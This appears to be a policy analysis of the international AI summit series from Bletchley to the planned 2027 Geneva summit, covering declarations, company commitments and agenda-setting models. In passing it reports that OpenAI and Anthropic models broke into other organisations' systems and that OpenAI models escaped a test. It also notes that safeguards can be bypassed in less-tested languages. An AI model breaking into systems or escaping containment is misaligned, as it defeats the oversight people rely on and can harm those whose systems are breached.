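| Economic growth and social good | Spreading uses of AI that work | Global AI Impact Commons |
| Safe and trusted AI | Security and trustworthiness | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
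| Science | Research tools and collaboration | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Inclusion for social empowerment | Access to information and services | A platform for exchanging good practice |
| Human capital | Skills, training and AI literacy | Principles for reskilling; a playbook on workforce development |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Energy and natural resources | Principles on efficient AI; a playbook on infrastructure |

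Five of the seven themes were mainly about bringing AI's benefits to more people; the other two were safe and trusted AI, and resilience. The work on human capital touched on possible job losses, but approached them through training. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy institute, reports that 24 countries endorsed the principles for reskilling. In the declaration, governments wrote of preparing for "a future AI driven economy" without mentioning that some people might lose their jobs.

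The Global AI Impact Commons is also biased towards good news. It collects AI projects that have helped particular groups, such as farmers or patients, and records the money, technology and partners each needed. One entry is Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms that is now being tested in African countries with similar legal traditions. Singh and colleagues suggest adding failures, including projects that harmed their users. I think this would be the most useful change, because a government about to automate its welfare payments could learn a lot from another country's mistakes.

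### What the safety group produced

The working group on safe and trusted AI held an official event at IIT Madras, an engineering institute in Chennai, two months before the summit. The event announcement, CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI*, describes the purpose as putting principles of AI safety and governance into practice. The working group's main product was the framework for the Trusted AI Commons, an open collection of tools for checking AI systems.

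The collection is meant to include benchmarks, methods for auditing systems and reducing bias, and guides to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Anyone may use it, but the designers had poorer countries particularly in mind. CPPR gives the example of officials in Nigeria or Tanzania who want to know whether an AI system used in government purchasing is fair. Few such countries have a well-funded testing institute, so shared tests could help them.

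That example concerns a deployed and quite possibly narrow system. The Commons therefore offers tools for a kind of software that the Bletchley programme barely covered, and its red-teaming guides could also help people who test frontier models. But no government has to use any of it, and it creates no liability for a company whose system fails. India provides a small secretariat, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and volunteers contribute the tools. Twenty-two countries and UNICEF had endorsed the framework by the end of February, including Brazil, France, Japan, Nigeria and the United Kingdom, but not the United States.

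The word "safety" largely disappeared between the working group's proposals and the official texts. Singh and colleagues write that the group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", which appears in the declaration as the Trusted AI Commons. The theme became "Secure and Trusted AI". Only one of the 12 outcome documents in IndiaAI's official list, *Key Outcomes*, has "safety" in its title, and it concerns children.

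### An open summit with closed meetings

The summit opened on 16 February at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in Delhi, and leaders and company chiefs gave their main speeches on 19 February. Twenty-two heads of state or government attended, along with delegations from more than 100 countries, and more than 300 exhibitors filled ten pavilions. Singh and colleagues put total attendance at about 600,000, while Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) gives 300,000. Even the lower figure is about 2,000 times the number of representatives at Bletchley.

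The public could attend on the first couple of days. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, described this as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers in AI. The open access also caused long queues, and some delegates could not reach their own panels. Perrigo (2026), in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, reported for TIME that the organisers restricted entry at short notice on the Thursday, so the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic spoke to a hall more than half empty.

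Political leaders and technology executives also had a leaders' plenary and a roundtable for chief executives. Civil society groups, trade unions and human rights defenders had no forum of similar rank, according to CPPR, which cites the website TechPolicy.Press. So although an engineering student could visit the exhibition, nobody at the leaders' meetings had the job of speaking for workers or people whom an AI system had misjudged.

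Commerce took up much of the week. The Brookings commentary, written by participants in the summit, described it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years, Fortune reported.

Discussion of safety continued in smaller sessions. Yoshua Bengio presented the new International AI Safety Report. An OECD panel discussed the Hiroshima reporting framework, under which AI developers disclose how they manage risks, and said a second version was coming. Brookings also lists AI Safety Connect, The Future Society and the Global Network Initiative among the organisations that held conversations about safety and testing. A recurring difficulty was that new models score so highly on existing tests that the results no longer reveal much. Participants found it easier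 to check whether a system was reliable at tasks it was known to do than to look for abilities nobody had yet noticed.

Some of the starkest warnings came from the main stage. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, could arrive within five years. According to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, Altman also suggested an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Neither the warnings nor the proposal affected the summit's declaration.

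### The declaration's three sentences

The passage on "Secure and Trusted AI" makes up about 100 of the declaration's roughly 900 words. In it, governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". They also recognise the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". Finally, they recognise the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note.

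The declaration does not contain the words "safety", "risk" or "frontier". It also does not mention biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, bias, privacy, disinformation or human rights. The news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), wrote that the declaration "struck a cautious tone" on risks ranging from misinformation and surveillance to new pathogens. That list is AFP's own, though a reader could easily attribute it to the governments. Fortune's description of the text as seeking ethical safeguards and transparency is generous, since the words "ethical" and "transparency" do not appear in it.

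Governments did say that it "remains important" to understand AI's "potential security aspects". This could mean protecting people from dangerous AI or protecting AI systems from hackers. The same sentence goes on to mention "security in AI systems", which suggests the second meaning, but the text is too vague to be sure.

The passage was finished well before the summit. The 10 February draft from the Council of the EU already has the same three sentences. Nobody reopened the wording after that, so nothing delegates heard from Bengio, the executives or the campaigners could have influenced it.

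### Who endorsed it

India delayed the declaration by a day, to Saturday 21 February, to collect as many endorsements as possible, according to Aletihad's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). It had 88 endorsements that day. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) gives the breakdown as 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development.

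IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February. The embassy's list has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. Singh and colleagues give 92 countries plus the two organisations, which is hard to reconcile with the government's figures. New India Samachar (2026), an official magazine, still gave 91 endorsers in the second half of March. The best count is therefore 89 countries, the EU and the UN agency.

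Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration. China had sent a smaller delegation than to Paris, perhaps because the summit fell in the week of the Chinese New Year. The American endorsement was more surprising because the United States had refused to endorse the Paris declaration, and especially because the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

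The text was easy for the United States to endorse. It doesn't mention inclusivity, diversity or the United Nations, which had reportedly put the Americans off in Paris, even though government posters across Delhi said that AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE". It also promises respect for "national sovereignty". Brookings sees the endorsement as a sign of some American openness to voluntary cooperation. That may be right, but adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel, endorsed the same text, so an endorsement reveals little about what a government is willing to do.

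### What the companies promised

Vaishnaw announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February, and 13 companies signed them. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI among the signatories. Amazon signed too, according to Singh and colleagues.

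The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments contain two promises. The minister lists four in the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), but the third and fourth only repeat parts of the second.

The companies agreed to publish anonymised and aggregated statistics on how people use their AI systems, either themselves or through international projects (Kumar 2026, *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework*). The stated purpose is to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and economic change. For instance, a labour ministry might learn from the statistics that accountants in its country had begun to hand much of their routine work to chatbots. Employment figures would show a change only later, after firms had stopped hiring.

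The other promise was to test AI systems in more languages and cultural settings, especially in the Global South. The companies would work together on tools and benchmarks for languages that existing tests cover poorly. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, call this the first promise of its kind and credit it to years of work by researchers and campaigners.

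The word "frontier" in the title refers loosely to the companies. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that developers build frontier systems only in the United States and, to a small extent, in China, which would exclude the four Indian signatories. The promises themselves concern who uses deployed systems, what they use them for, and how well the systems work in languages such as Tamil. Neither promise requires a company to look for dangerous abilities or to hold back a model that has them, though Fortune headed its account "A pair of safety commitments". The companies' promises in Seoul did require both, as IAPS points out, although several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

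Testing in more languages could still make AI safer. A model might refuse to help with a poison when asked in English but comply in a language its developers rarely tested. It might also give sound medical advice in one language and harmful advice in another. Whether the New Delhi tests find such failures depends on what the companies decide to measure, because the promise the minister announced was only that AI should work "effectively" across languages.

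### A turn away from safety, or back to it?

According to Brookings, the summit completed a shift in the series' main focus from safety to diffusion, or getting AI into wider use around the world. The official texts support this. Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, six in Paris's and none in New Delhi's.

Those counts slightly exaggerate the change, because governments were also changing their vocabulary. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes, which went on testing models for national security risks. The Trusted AI Commons is also safety work under another name. The declaration names no danger from AI under any label, which is better evidence for the Brookings reading than the counts are.

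Ashley Casovan had nearly the opposite impression, writing in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that the week "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at Bletchley. She runs the AI governance centre at the IAPP, a professional association that began in privacy, and had expected less talk of global cooperation and shared tools. At a meeting of the Global Partnership on AI alongside the summit, most attendees discussed how countries could share resources and expertise.

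Casovan was describing how willing governments were to work together. They mostly wanted to work on getting more value from AI, whereas at Bletchley they had wanted to understand the most dangerous models. She was pleased to hear responsible AI treated as an important part of governance, so the summit was not purely commercial. But her account gives little reason to think that governments had returned to frontier risks.

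### Did neglected countries get a fair hearing?

The best argument for the New Delhi agenda is that earlier summits had given little time to what many countries most wanted to discuss. Fewer than one person in five speaks English, as Casovan notes, yet developers have done most of their work in it. Languages came up in almost every session she attended. For people who cannot use AI in their own language, better safeguards on the newest English-language model are not the obvious priority.

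Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing company, liked the summit's motto about welfare and happiness for all and told Perrigo that no credible summit in the West would have used it. She thought the motto made it respectable to talk about whether AI helps people to flourish. This is a fair point, since the benefits promised at earlier summits in the series had mostly been investment and growth.

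These countries were heard, but they did not gain much more power. According to Fortune, the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and the declaration sidestepped this. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, argue that countries of the Global South are still offering up their resources, land and populations to help others expand AI. Some large developing countries, including Nigeria and South Africa, are missing from the list of endorsers. Nigeria did back the Trusted AI Commons, so its absence need not mean that it disagreed.

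The harms also matter to India because of its own plans for data centres. The Indian companies Reliance and Adani pledged $110 billion and $100 billion respectively, largely for data centres, in the same week that governments endorsed principles on efficient AI. Most of India's existing data centres are in cities that are very short of water. Singh and colleagues cite an estimate that the centres' water use will more than double between 2025 and 2030, and note that developers can build data centres without a full environmental impact assessment.

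Jobs were another gap in the discussions. India has a large technology workforce, and the visiting executives were promoting tools that write software. Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations", as well as on electricity and the effects on artists.

### Why critics on both sides were disappointed

Amnesty International concluded that the summit had failed to secure concrete commitments against "destructive practices" by governments and companies. According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism*, these practices included predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare. In 2024 Amnesty had warned that faulty data and bias in such welfare systems, in India and elsewhere, could cut people off from benefits they need. This problem clearly fitted the summit's theme of social empowerment, but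 under that heading governments wrote only about encouraging people to adopt AI.

Other critics who focus on present harms agreed. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, said the event promised "little more than spectacle". A coalition of similar groups complained that the summit had not taken up calls for transparency duties and independent oversight. Amba Kak, who had addressed the leaders at Bletchley, called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises". Dawn reported that, in her view, the American endorsement showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda and that the agenda would not meaningfully protect the public.

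Kak's inference about industry is plausible, though the United States could also have signed simply because the declaration required nothing of it. Her complaint that the declaration is generic is easier to confirm, because nothing in it would help someone challenge a loan refusal made by a scoring program.

Those who worry most about frontier systems made much the same complaint. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks "didn't make it to the official outcome". He was right about loss of control but not quite right about child safety, since India's list of outcomes does include the document on it. IAPS contrasted the executives' forecasts that superhuman AI would arrive soon with a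 declaration that it found largely aspirational and partly borrowed from old UN resolutions.

Both groups were disappointed because the summit had replaced discussion of severe risks mainly with discussion of benefits. India asked how to spread AI more widely. If it had instead replaced biological weapons with discriminatory policing on the agenda, it would have pleased Amnesty and annoyed Brakel. India then sought the agreement of as many governments as possible. Some of them would probably have resisted a sentence against biometric surveillance, and the United States was unlikely to accept binding rules on frontier models.

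Stuart Russell, who had been scathing about the Paris summit, was milder about New Delhi. He called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and said the most important thing was that there were any at all. He hoped they would start a process leading to binding international agreements on safety. Amnesty also wants binding rules, but in national law and for systems that police and welfare offices already use.

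## Who decides what a summit discusses?

The first four summits had such different programmes mainly because a different government was in charge each time, and no rule obliges a host to keep its predecessor's topics. DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats, wrote in Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* that previous summits had "reflected the character of their hosts". Lucia Velasco, an economist at Oxford, and her co-authors reached much the same conclusion in a January 2025 policy memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*.

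### How a host builds the agenda

The host starts by naming the event. Britain put "safety" in the title of its summit. France removed the word about nine months before the Paris meeting, an early sign that the programme would cover other issues as well as frontier risks.

The host government also appoints someone to lead the preparations. For Paris it was Anne Bouverot, who wanted to give AI's opportunities more attention.

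The host then defines the subject in writing. Britain's first announcement promised a summit on "the risks of AI, including frontier systems", according to Garfinkel and Heim's *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* That description was broad enough to include a session on hiring software. The scoping paper later limited the summit to frontier AI and a few dangerous narrow systems. This decision probably did more than any other to focus Bletchley on frontier risks.

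The host also chooses the guests. Garfinkel and Heim report that several experts argued for inviting China at a workshop the Centre for the Governance of AI held before Bletchley. These experts thought the summit might be the only chance to include China in productive talks, because the OECD and the G7 would leave it out. One attendee warned that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Britain invited China and so brought a major AI power into the declaration on frontier risks, but reached the agreement on testing in a smaller group.

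The preparatory groups come next. India set up seven, one of which covered safety. Even if that group had worked only on frontier risks, those risks would have been a small part of the preparations.

The host also allots rooms and speaking time, sometimes very late. In Paris, panels on AI safety dropped out of the official programme at the last minute, according to *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), a briefing by the consultancy DGA Group. A panel on Yoshua Bengio's scientific report ended up at a side event. At least one safety discussion stayed in the official forum, but the changes reduced the attention frontier risks received.

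Finally, the host drafts the declaration and negotiates it with other governments. Before its summit opened, India had settled the passage on secure and trusted AI, which did not mention frontier AI.

A topic can drop out at any of these steps, so it needs the host's support at all of them. This is also true of broad issues such as bias, which was on the ministers' programme in Seoul but appeared in neither of the summit's texts.

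### Four ways to set an agenda

The table summarises Velasco and colleagues' comparison of the present system with three alternatives. One of the examples, the G20, is a forum of major economies.

| Model | How it works | Existing example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host-led | Each host consults experts but makes the final decisions | The AI summits so far | Clear responsibility, and freedom to take up new concerns | Topics change from year to year, and unfinished work may lapse |
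| Multiple workstreams | Parallel groups, such as businesses or campaigners, develop their own agendas and send recommendations to the main meeting | The G20 and the Paris summit | Specialist knowledge and a wider range of views | High cost, and groups that work in isolation |
| Coordinated succession | Three successive hosts agree an 18-month framework, within which each sets its own priorities | The EU's presidency trio | Continuity, so others can plan ahead | Larger countries may dominate, and hosts have less room to respond to events |
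| Steering committee | An international committee sets long-term priorities and the host adapts them | The Global Partnership on AI, in the past | Expertise and a memory of earlier work | Members may disagree, and one interest group may gain too much influence |

The host-led model gives a government a strong motive to make its summit succeed, because it chose the subject. But the quality of the agenda depends on what the host knows and cares about. Velasco and colleagues note that the early summits benefited from their hosts' expertise in the safety of advanced AI, which later hosts might not have to the same degree. The model also makes it easy to lose unfinished work. For example, the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers planned in Seoul never reached the Paris statement.

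Workstreams bring in more people without necessarily giving them more power. For example, the word "safety" was dropped from the name of the Indian safety group's main product. A host can set up many working groups and still have complete control over what reaches the leaders.

Coordinated succession comes from the European Union, where governments take turns chairing meetings of ministers for six months each, and three consecutive chairs plan their 18 months together. This system belongs to the Council of the EU, though the memo attributes it to the European Council, where heads of government meet. An 18-month plan would have suited the AI summits when they were due every six months. Since Paris, the intervals have grown to 12 and then 16 months, so a framework for India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates would have to last almost two years at least.

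AI can change a lot in that time. If three hosts had agreed a framework at New Delhi in February 2026, it would have been before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Velasco and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend regular reviews, which would matter at least as much as the original framework.

A steering committee's success depends mostly on its members. In their memo, Velasco and colleagues warn that members from outside government can be tokens with no influence on decisions. They propose a committee of countries that lead in AI, and only members could bid to host a summit. They suggest 15 possible members plus the EU. The list includes no country in Africa or Latin America, and it omits Switzerland. If governments had adopted these rules and this membership in early 2025, Switzerland could not have hosted the 2027 summit,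 even though the memo recommends neutral venues.

Velasco and colleagues propose combining several models. Three successive hosts would coordinate their work, and the committee would keep a roadmap covering several years. The agenda would have two tracks, with the committee setting the one on advanced AI and the host setting the one on wider public questions. But each host would also "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables", so a host that disliked the committee's priorities could discuss them and still leave them out of the results, much as happened in Paris. Governments might refuse to host without that authority, but it weakens the promise of continuity.

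### Who wrote the proposal

Many of the memo's 30 authors, including Bengio, work on the safety or governance of advanced AI. Another author, Henry de Zoete, led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and was its joint lead negotiator for Seoul. Imane Bello, also an author, was leading the Future of Life Institute's work on the Paris summit. Two authors, Don Wallace and Joslyn Barnhart, work for Google DeepMind.

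These connections matter most for the central recommendation, to keep the series focused on advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues also want leading AI companies in the core group, possibly as observers, and Google DeepMind would be an obvious candidate. But the authors also include international relations scholars and several researchers from Chinese institutions, and the memo states that not every author agrees with every recommendation. The memo also draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits, who have experience that few outsiders have.

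This concern applies less to the comparison of the four models because the comparison would hold for a summit on any subject. Three successive hosts could use an 18-month framework to work on discrimination in hiring as easily as on biological weapons.

### What a troika or a small secretariat would add

In a troika, the previous, current and next hosts coordinate. The G20 uses this arrangement to pass on knowledge without creating a permanent institution. For the AI summits, the three governments could also agree on the guest list, which would make it harder for one host to drop a participant it found inconvenient. A troika costs little, but Velasco and colleagues warn that its records may be patchy and that knowledge may still be lost when officials leave.

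A small secretariat would provide more continuity. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* recommends one in which a few permanent staff work with a team from each summit's host. They could keep a list of promises and follow up on each one. At Paris, for example, they could have compared the companies' new safety frameworks, which no official session did.

A fully independent secretariat could track promises with more authority and would answer to no single host. But governments would have to negotiate its funding and decide where to put it. If the OECD ran it, China, which is not an OECD member, would have reason to distrust it.

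Velasco and colleagues weigh these benefits against the possible loss of the host's political commitment. They reason that a government works hard on a summit when it can adapt the event to its own interests. The personal involvement of its president or prime minister then helps its negotiators get promises from other participants. If a committee fixed the agenda in advance, leaders might lose interest and the summit might become less useful.

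Little evidence supports this trade-off so far. The memo acknowledges that the determination of particular leaders in Britain and France may explain the high level of engagement. India later set its own agenda and attracted a good number of leaders, but no AI summit has yet tried a shared agenda, so the two approaches can't be compared. The G20 has a troika and still attracts national leaders, which suggests that at least light coordination need not deter them.

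Governments have acted on part of this advice. The memo recommended naming the next three hosts within six months. Governments took longer, but the hosts up to 2028 are now known, and President Guy Parmelin of Switzerland has said he looks forward to working with the United Arab Emirates, Digital Watch reported. But the July 2026 update to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* still called for coordinated agendas and a more durable secretariat.

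### Who can influence the host?

The heads of AI companies have influence because hosts want them to come. Only they can make promises about their own models, and Garfinkel and Heim listed such promises among the six main kinds of result Bletchley might produce. A host therefore has a reason to choose topics that executives are willing to discuss. At New Delhi, executives joined heads of state at closed-door events, according to Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026). Alanoca and Okolo write in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* (2026) that the summit was criticized for "corporate capture" and for physically excluding civil society.

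Company chiefs gave some of the strongest warnings about frontier risks at New Delhi, so we can't assume that companies always push those risks off the agenda. Their presence may do more to keep out binding rules, or topics such as the concentration of power in a few firms. But the evidence for that is circumstantial, because the closed meetings leave no public record of who asked for what.

The Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event of the Geneva summit will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Switzerland has promised that sponsors' money will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. The promise is sensible, but it covers only financial contributions. A company that pays nothing can still have influence if the host wants its chief executive on stage.

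Campaigners and researchers influence agendas mostly through consultations. The organisers of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reported that governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. So a host that listened only to governments would probably hear less demand for safety than one that also asked companies, academics and campaigners. But "safety" was a broad category in that consultation, and those who chose it were not necessarily asking for more discussion of frontier risks.

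Even a seat on an official committee may not give much control over the agenda. A representative of Partnership on AI, a group of companies and campaigners, sat on the Paris steering committee and praised the breadth of the consultation. Yet Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* says the French government chose to move away from safety.

Co-hosts have a stronger position because they share the work. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which probably helps explain why one of the two ministerial sessions continued the Bletchley agenda. As co-chair in Paris, India may instead have helped move the agenda towards AI's benefits, since it later took that move further. Velasco and colleagues think joint hosting provides continuity but warn that two hosts who disagree could reach deadlock.

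Any invited government can also refuse to sign the declaration. France still published its statement without the United States and Britain. But India wanted as many endorsements as possible, which gave reluctant governments more influence over the wording. The United States, for example, endorsed India's text, which left out the terms it had reportedly disliked in Paris.

Refusing to sign seems to work better for removing a topic than for adding one. Britain complained that the Paris statement did too little on national security, but a year later it endorsed a New Delhi text that was vague on the subject. A government that wants frontier risks on the agenda would probably do better to co-host or help with the preparations than to threaten not to sign at the end.

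### Geneva 2027: an agenda still being made

On 25 June 2025, Switzerland stated that it intended to host an AI summit in 2027 (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). Parmelin confirmed the plan at New Delhi in February 2026. A day later, Ambassador Thomas Schneider of the Federal Office of Communications said that the Swiss had ideas of their own but had "not yet decided about the focus". He described Switzerland as a facilitator that would look for subjects on which others already wanted to make progress.

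Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, also compared AI to engines. Governments regulate engines as well as vehicles, roads and drivers, and their rules are more uniform for aircraft than for cars, which people use locally. By this reasoning, governments would need rules for both frontier models and the systems that people build with them. Schneider did not single out either as a topic for the summit.

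The consultation began with an invitation-only roundtable in Zurich on 1 April 2026. The organisers were GenAI Zürich, which runs an AI conference, and the ICT4Peace Foundation, which works on technology and international security. Schneider and another Swiss ambassador, Markus Reubi, helped chair the roundtable. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) reports that an online call had by then also brought in 55 written submissions, 52 of them with substantive answers. The organisers did not aim for a representative survey.

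They reported four main findings:

- **Swiss strengths:** Participants valued Switzerland's reputation for neutrality, its research institutions and its practical approach to regulation.
- **Practical results:** They were frustrated with declarations of principle and wanted things that people could use afterwards, such as templates for auditing AI systems.
- **Priority subjects:** The clearest were trusted and "sovereign" digital infrastructure, which would make countries less dependent on a few providers, and AI's effects on security, humanitarian law and human rights.
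- **An open process:** Participants wanted the host to explain how it set the agenda, chose participants and used the advice it received.

Frontier risks were not among the main findings. The security concerns were mostly about military use, autonomous systems and surveillance. Some roundtable participants wanted to move the debate from "risk rhetoric alone" towards resilience and good practice. Many of the written submissions asked for compatible ways of classifying risks and evaluating safety in different countries, which could apply equally to frontier models and to a hospital's diagnostic software.

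The questions probably influenced these answers. They were about what Switzerland does well and which Swiss tools could be presented at the summit, partly to show off the country's "innovation potential" (ICT4Peace, 2026). Someone answering them is more likely to suggest an open Swiss language model than a plan for dealing with an AI system that evades human control.

A more international group gave different answers at an online workshop on 6 May, which the Federal Office of Communications co-hosted with civil society organisations. More than 65 people from five regions took part. Human rights were the top priority in every region, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Participants wanted the summit to cover frontier risks and also present harms, such as biometric surveillance and data centres' water use. They also asked for a formal role in setting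 the agenda and for money to help people from poorer countries attend.

At that workshop, Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the summit series more permanent without duplicating the UN's work. If they succeeded, Switzerland would be the first host to give later hosts something like the structure Velasco and colleagues want. The officials had not decided the summit's format, date or scope.

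Many of those decisions followed over the summer. In June, the foreign ministry's Katharina Frey explained in ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026) that the government had chosen the name "Geneva AI Summit" to reflect Swiss neutrality. Like the Seoul summit's name, it refers to the place and not to a subject such as safety, action or impact.

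Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced at the UN dialogue in July that the Geneva summit would take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he said Switzerland would emphasise the participation of all countries, including developing ones, and governance that works in practice. Speaking for about 40 countries, he also warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. These are broad issues, though frontier models can make some of them worse.

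On 12 August, the government adopted the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity and progress for all, and "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". The word "use" fits a chatbot or a hiring tool better than a model still in testing, although OpenAI had disclosed the month before that its models had escaped from a test. However, the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the plan should leave room for new developments.

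The government also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit. She will coordinate the preparations and help decide the summit's practical focus. Rösti's department leads the work within the administration. Bouverot's role in Paris suggests that Gianotti's own view of frontier risks could matter a good deal to the agenda.

Outside organisations can influence the discussion through "Road to Geneva", a series of approved events before the summit. Trust Valley, a digital security network around Lake Geneva, held one in Lausanne in September on sovereignty, security and governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). C4DT, a university centre for digital trust, planned another for 10 November. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), the programme for that event, mentions frontier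 models mainly because American export controls had shown how heavily smaller countries depend on them. The worry there is about losing access to the models rather than about what they might do.

By early December 2026, the Swiss government had published no session, working group or priority specifically on frontier risks. The subject has some advocates in the preparations, including ICT4Peace, which has contributed a paper on governing "advanced and extreme AI risks", listed in its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit*. But the official plans contain only a general promise of safe use, which could lead to discussion of anything from loss of control to reliable customer service.

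Switzerland still has to settle the guest list, sessions, speakers and any declaration for the Geneva summit, which is more than six months away. Britain published the Bletchley programme only 16 days before that summit opened, so the Swiss have time to add a session on frontier risks without changing their theme.

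## Does a narrow agenda achieve more than a broad one?

After the Paris summit, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh advised against trying to steer the next one back towards the aims of Bletchley. He argued in a RUSI article that an agenda combining extreme risks with faster AI development, diversity and social harms would increase tensions between people with different priorities and lead, at best, to "watered down outputs". He wanted safety and security to have their own processes. *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, by Velasco and colleagues, similarly argues that a clear scope helps an international initiative avoid duplication, attract participants and make progress.

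Such arguments suggest that a small summit on a bounded subject will achieve more than a large one on many subjects. To test this, we count four things as achievements: a new institution that goes on working, a promise specific enough for an outsider to check, evidence that somebody kept it, and a change in the law or in how companies behave. We don't count attendance, or signatures, since a government can endorse a text that doesn't commit it to anything. We also leave out investment announcements, because investors might have spent the money anyway.

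| Summit | Participants | Scope | Most specific promises | Known follow-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | About 150 representatives | Frontier risks | Testing of new models with governments; a scientific report | Slow access for testers at first; an interim report and two full editions |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders online; ministers from about 30 countries | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Company safety frameworks; a network of institutes; proposals on risk thresholds | 12 of 20 companies published frameworks; the network still meets; no thresholds in the Paris statement |
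| Paris, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Five themes, one of them trust | A platform for public interest AI; observatories on energy and jobs | Launches, with uncertain later results |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 300,000 to 600,000, including the public | Seven themes, mostly about benefits | Company statistics on AI use; tests in more languages; shared tools for checking AI | Too recent to judge |

The two early summits achieved more than the later ones, but Seoul's results are hard to credit to a narrow agenda. Half of its ministerial programme was about broad harms, yet it produced the most specific company promises of the series. Those promises covered only frontier AI, so the scope of a promise may matter more than the scope of the summit.

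### What companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first 16 companies to join included Amazon, OpenAI, Naver in South Korea and Zhipu in China. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it. They also promised to set thresholds in advance above which severe risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and assign people and resources to the work. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they would not develop or release the model.

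Suppose tests show that a new chatbot could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and that users can easily bypass its safeguards. A company whose framework treats this risk as intolerable has promised not to release the chatbot, regardless of demand.

Each company also promised to publish its framework by the Paris summit, which outsiders could easily check. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, four more companies had joined the original 16, and 12 of the 20 had published frameworks, including ten of the original 16.

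METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists no framework for six of the other eight, including Mistral, Inflection AI and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

The deadline probably made a difference. METR's analysis covered three companies' policies in August 2024 and twelve in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit (METR, 2025). But the companies did not invent these policies for the summits. Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit.

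Publishing a framework is also easier than keeping the whole promise. Shortly after the deadline, the Midas Project, a watchdog, found that most of the 16 companies had fallen short on at least one component, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The group named Meta, xAI and Mistral. METR still listed xAI's framework as a draft that March.

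### How good are the frameworks?

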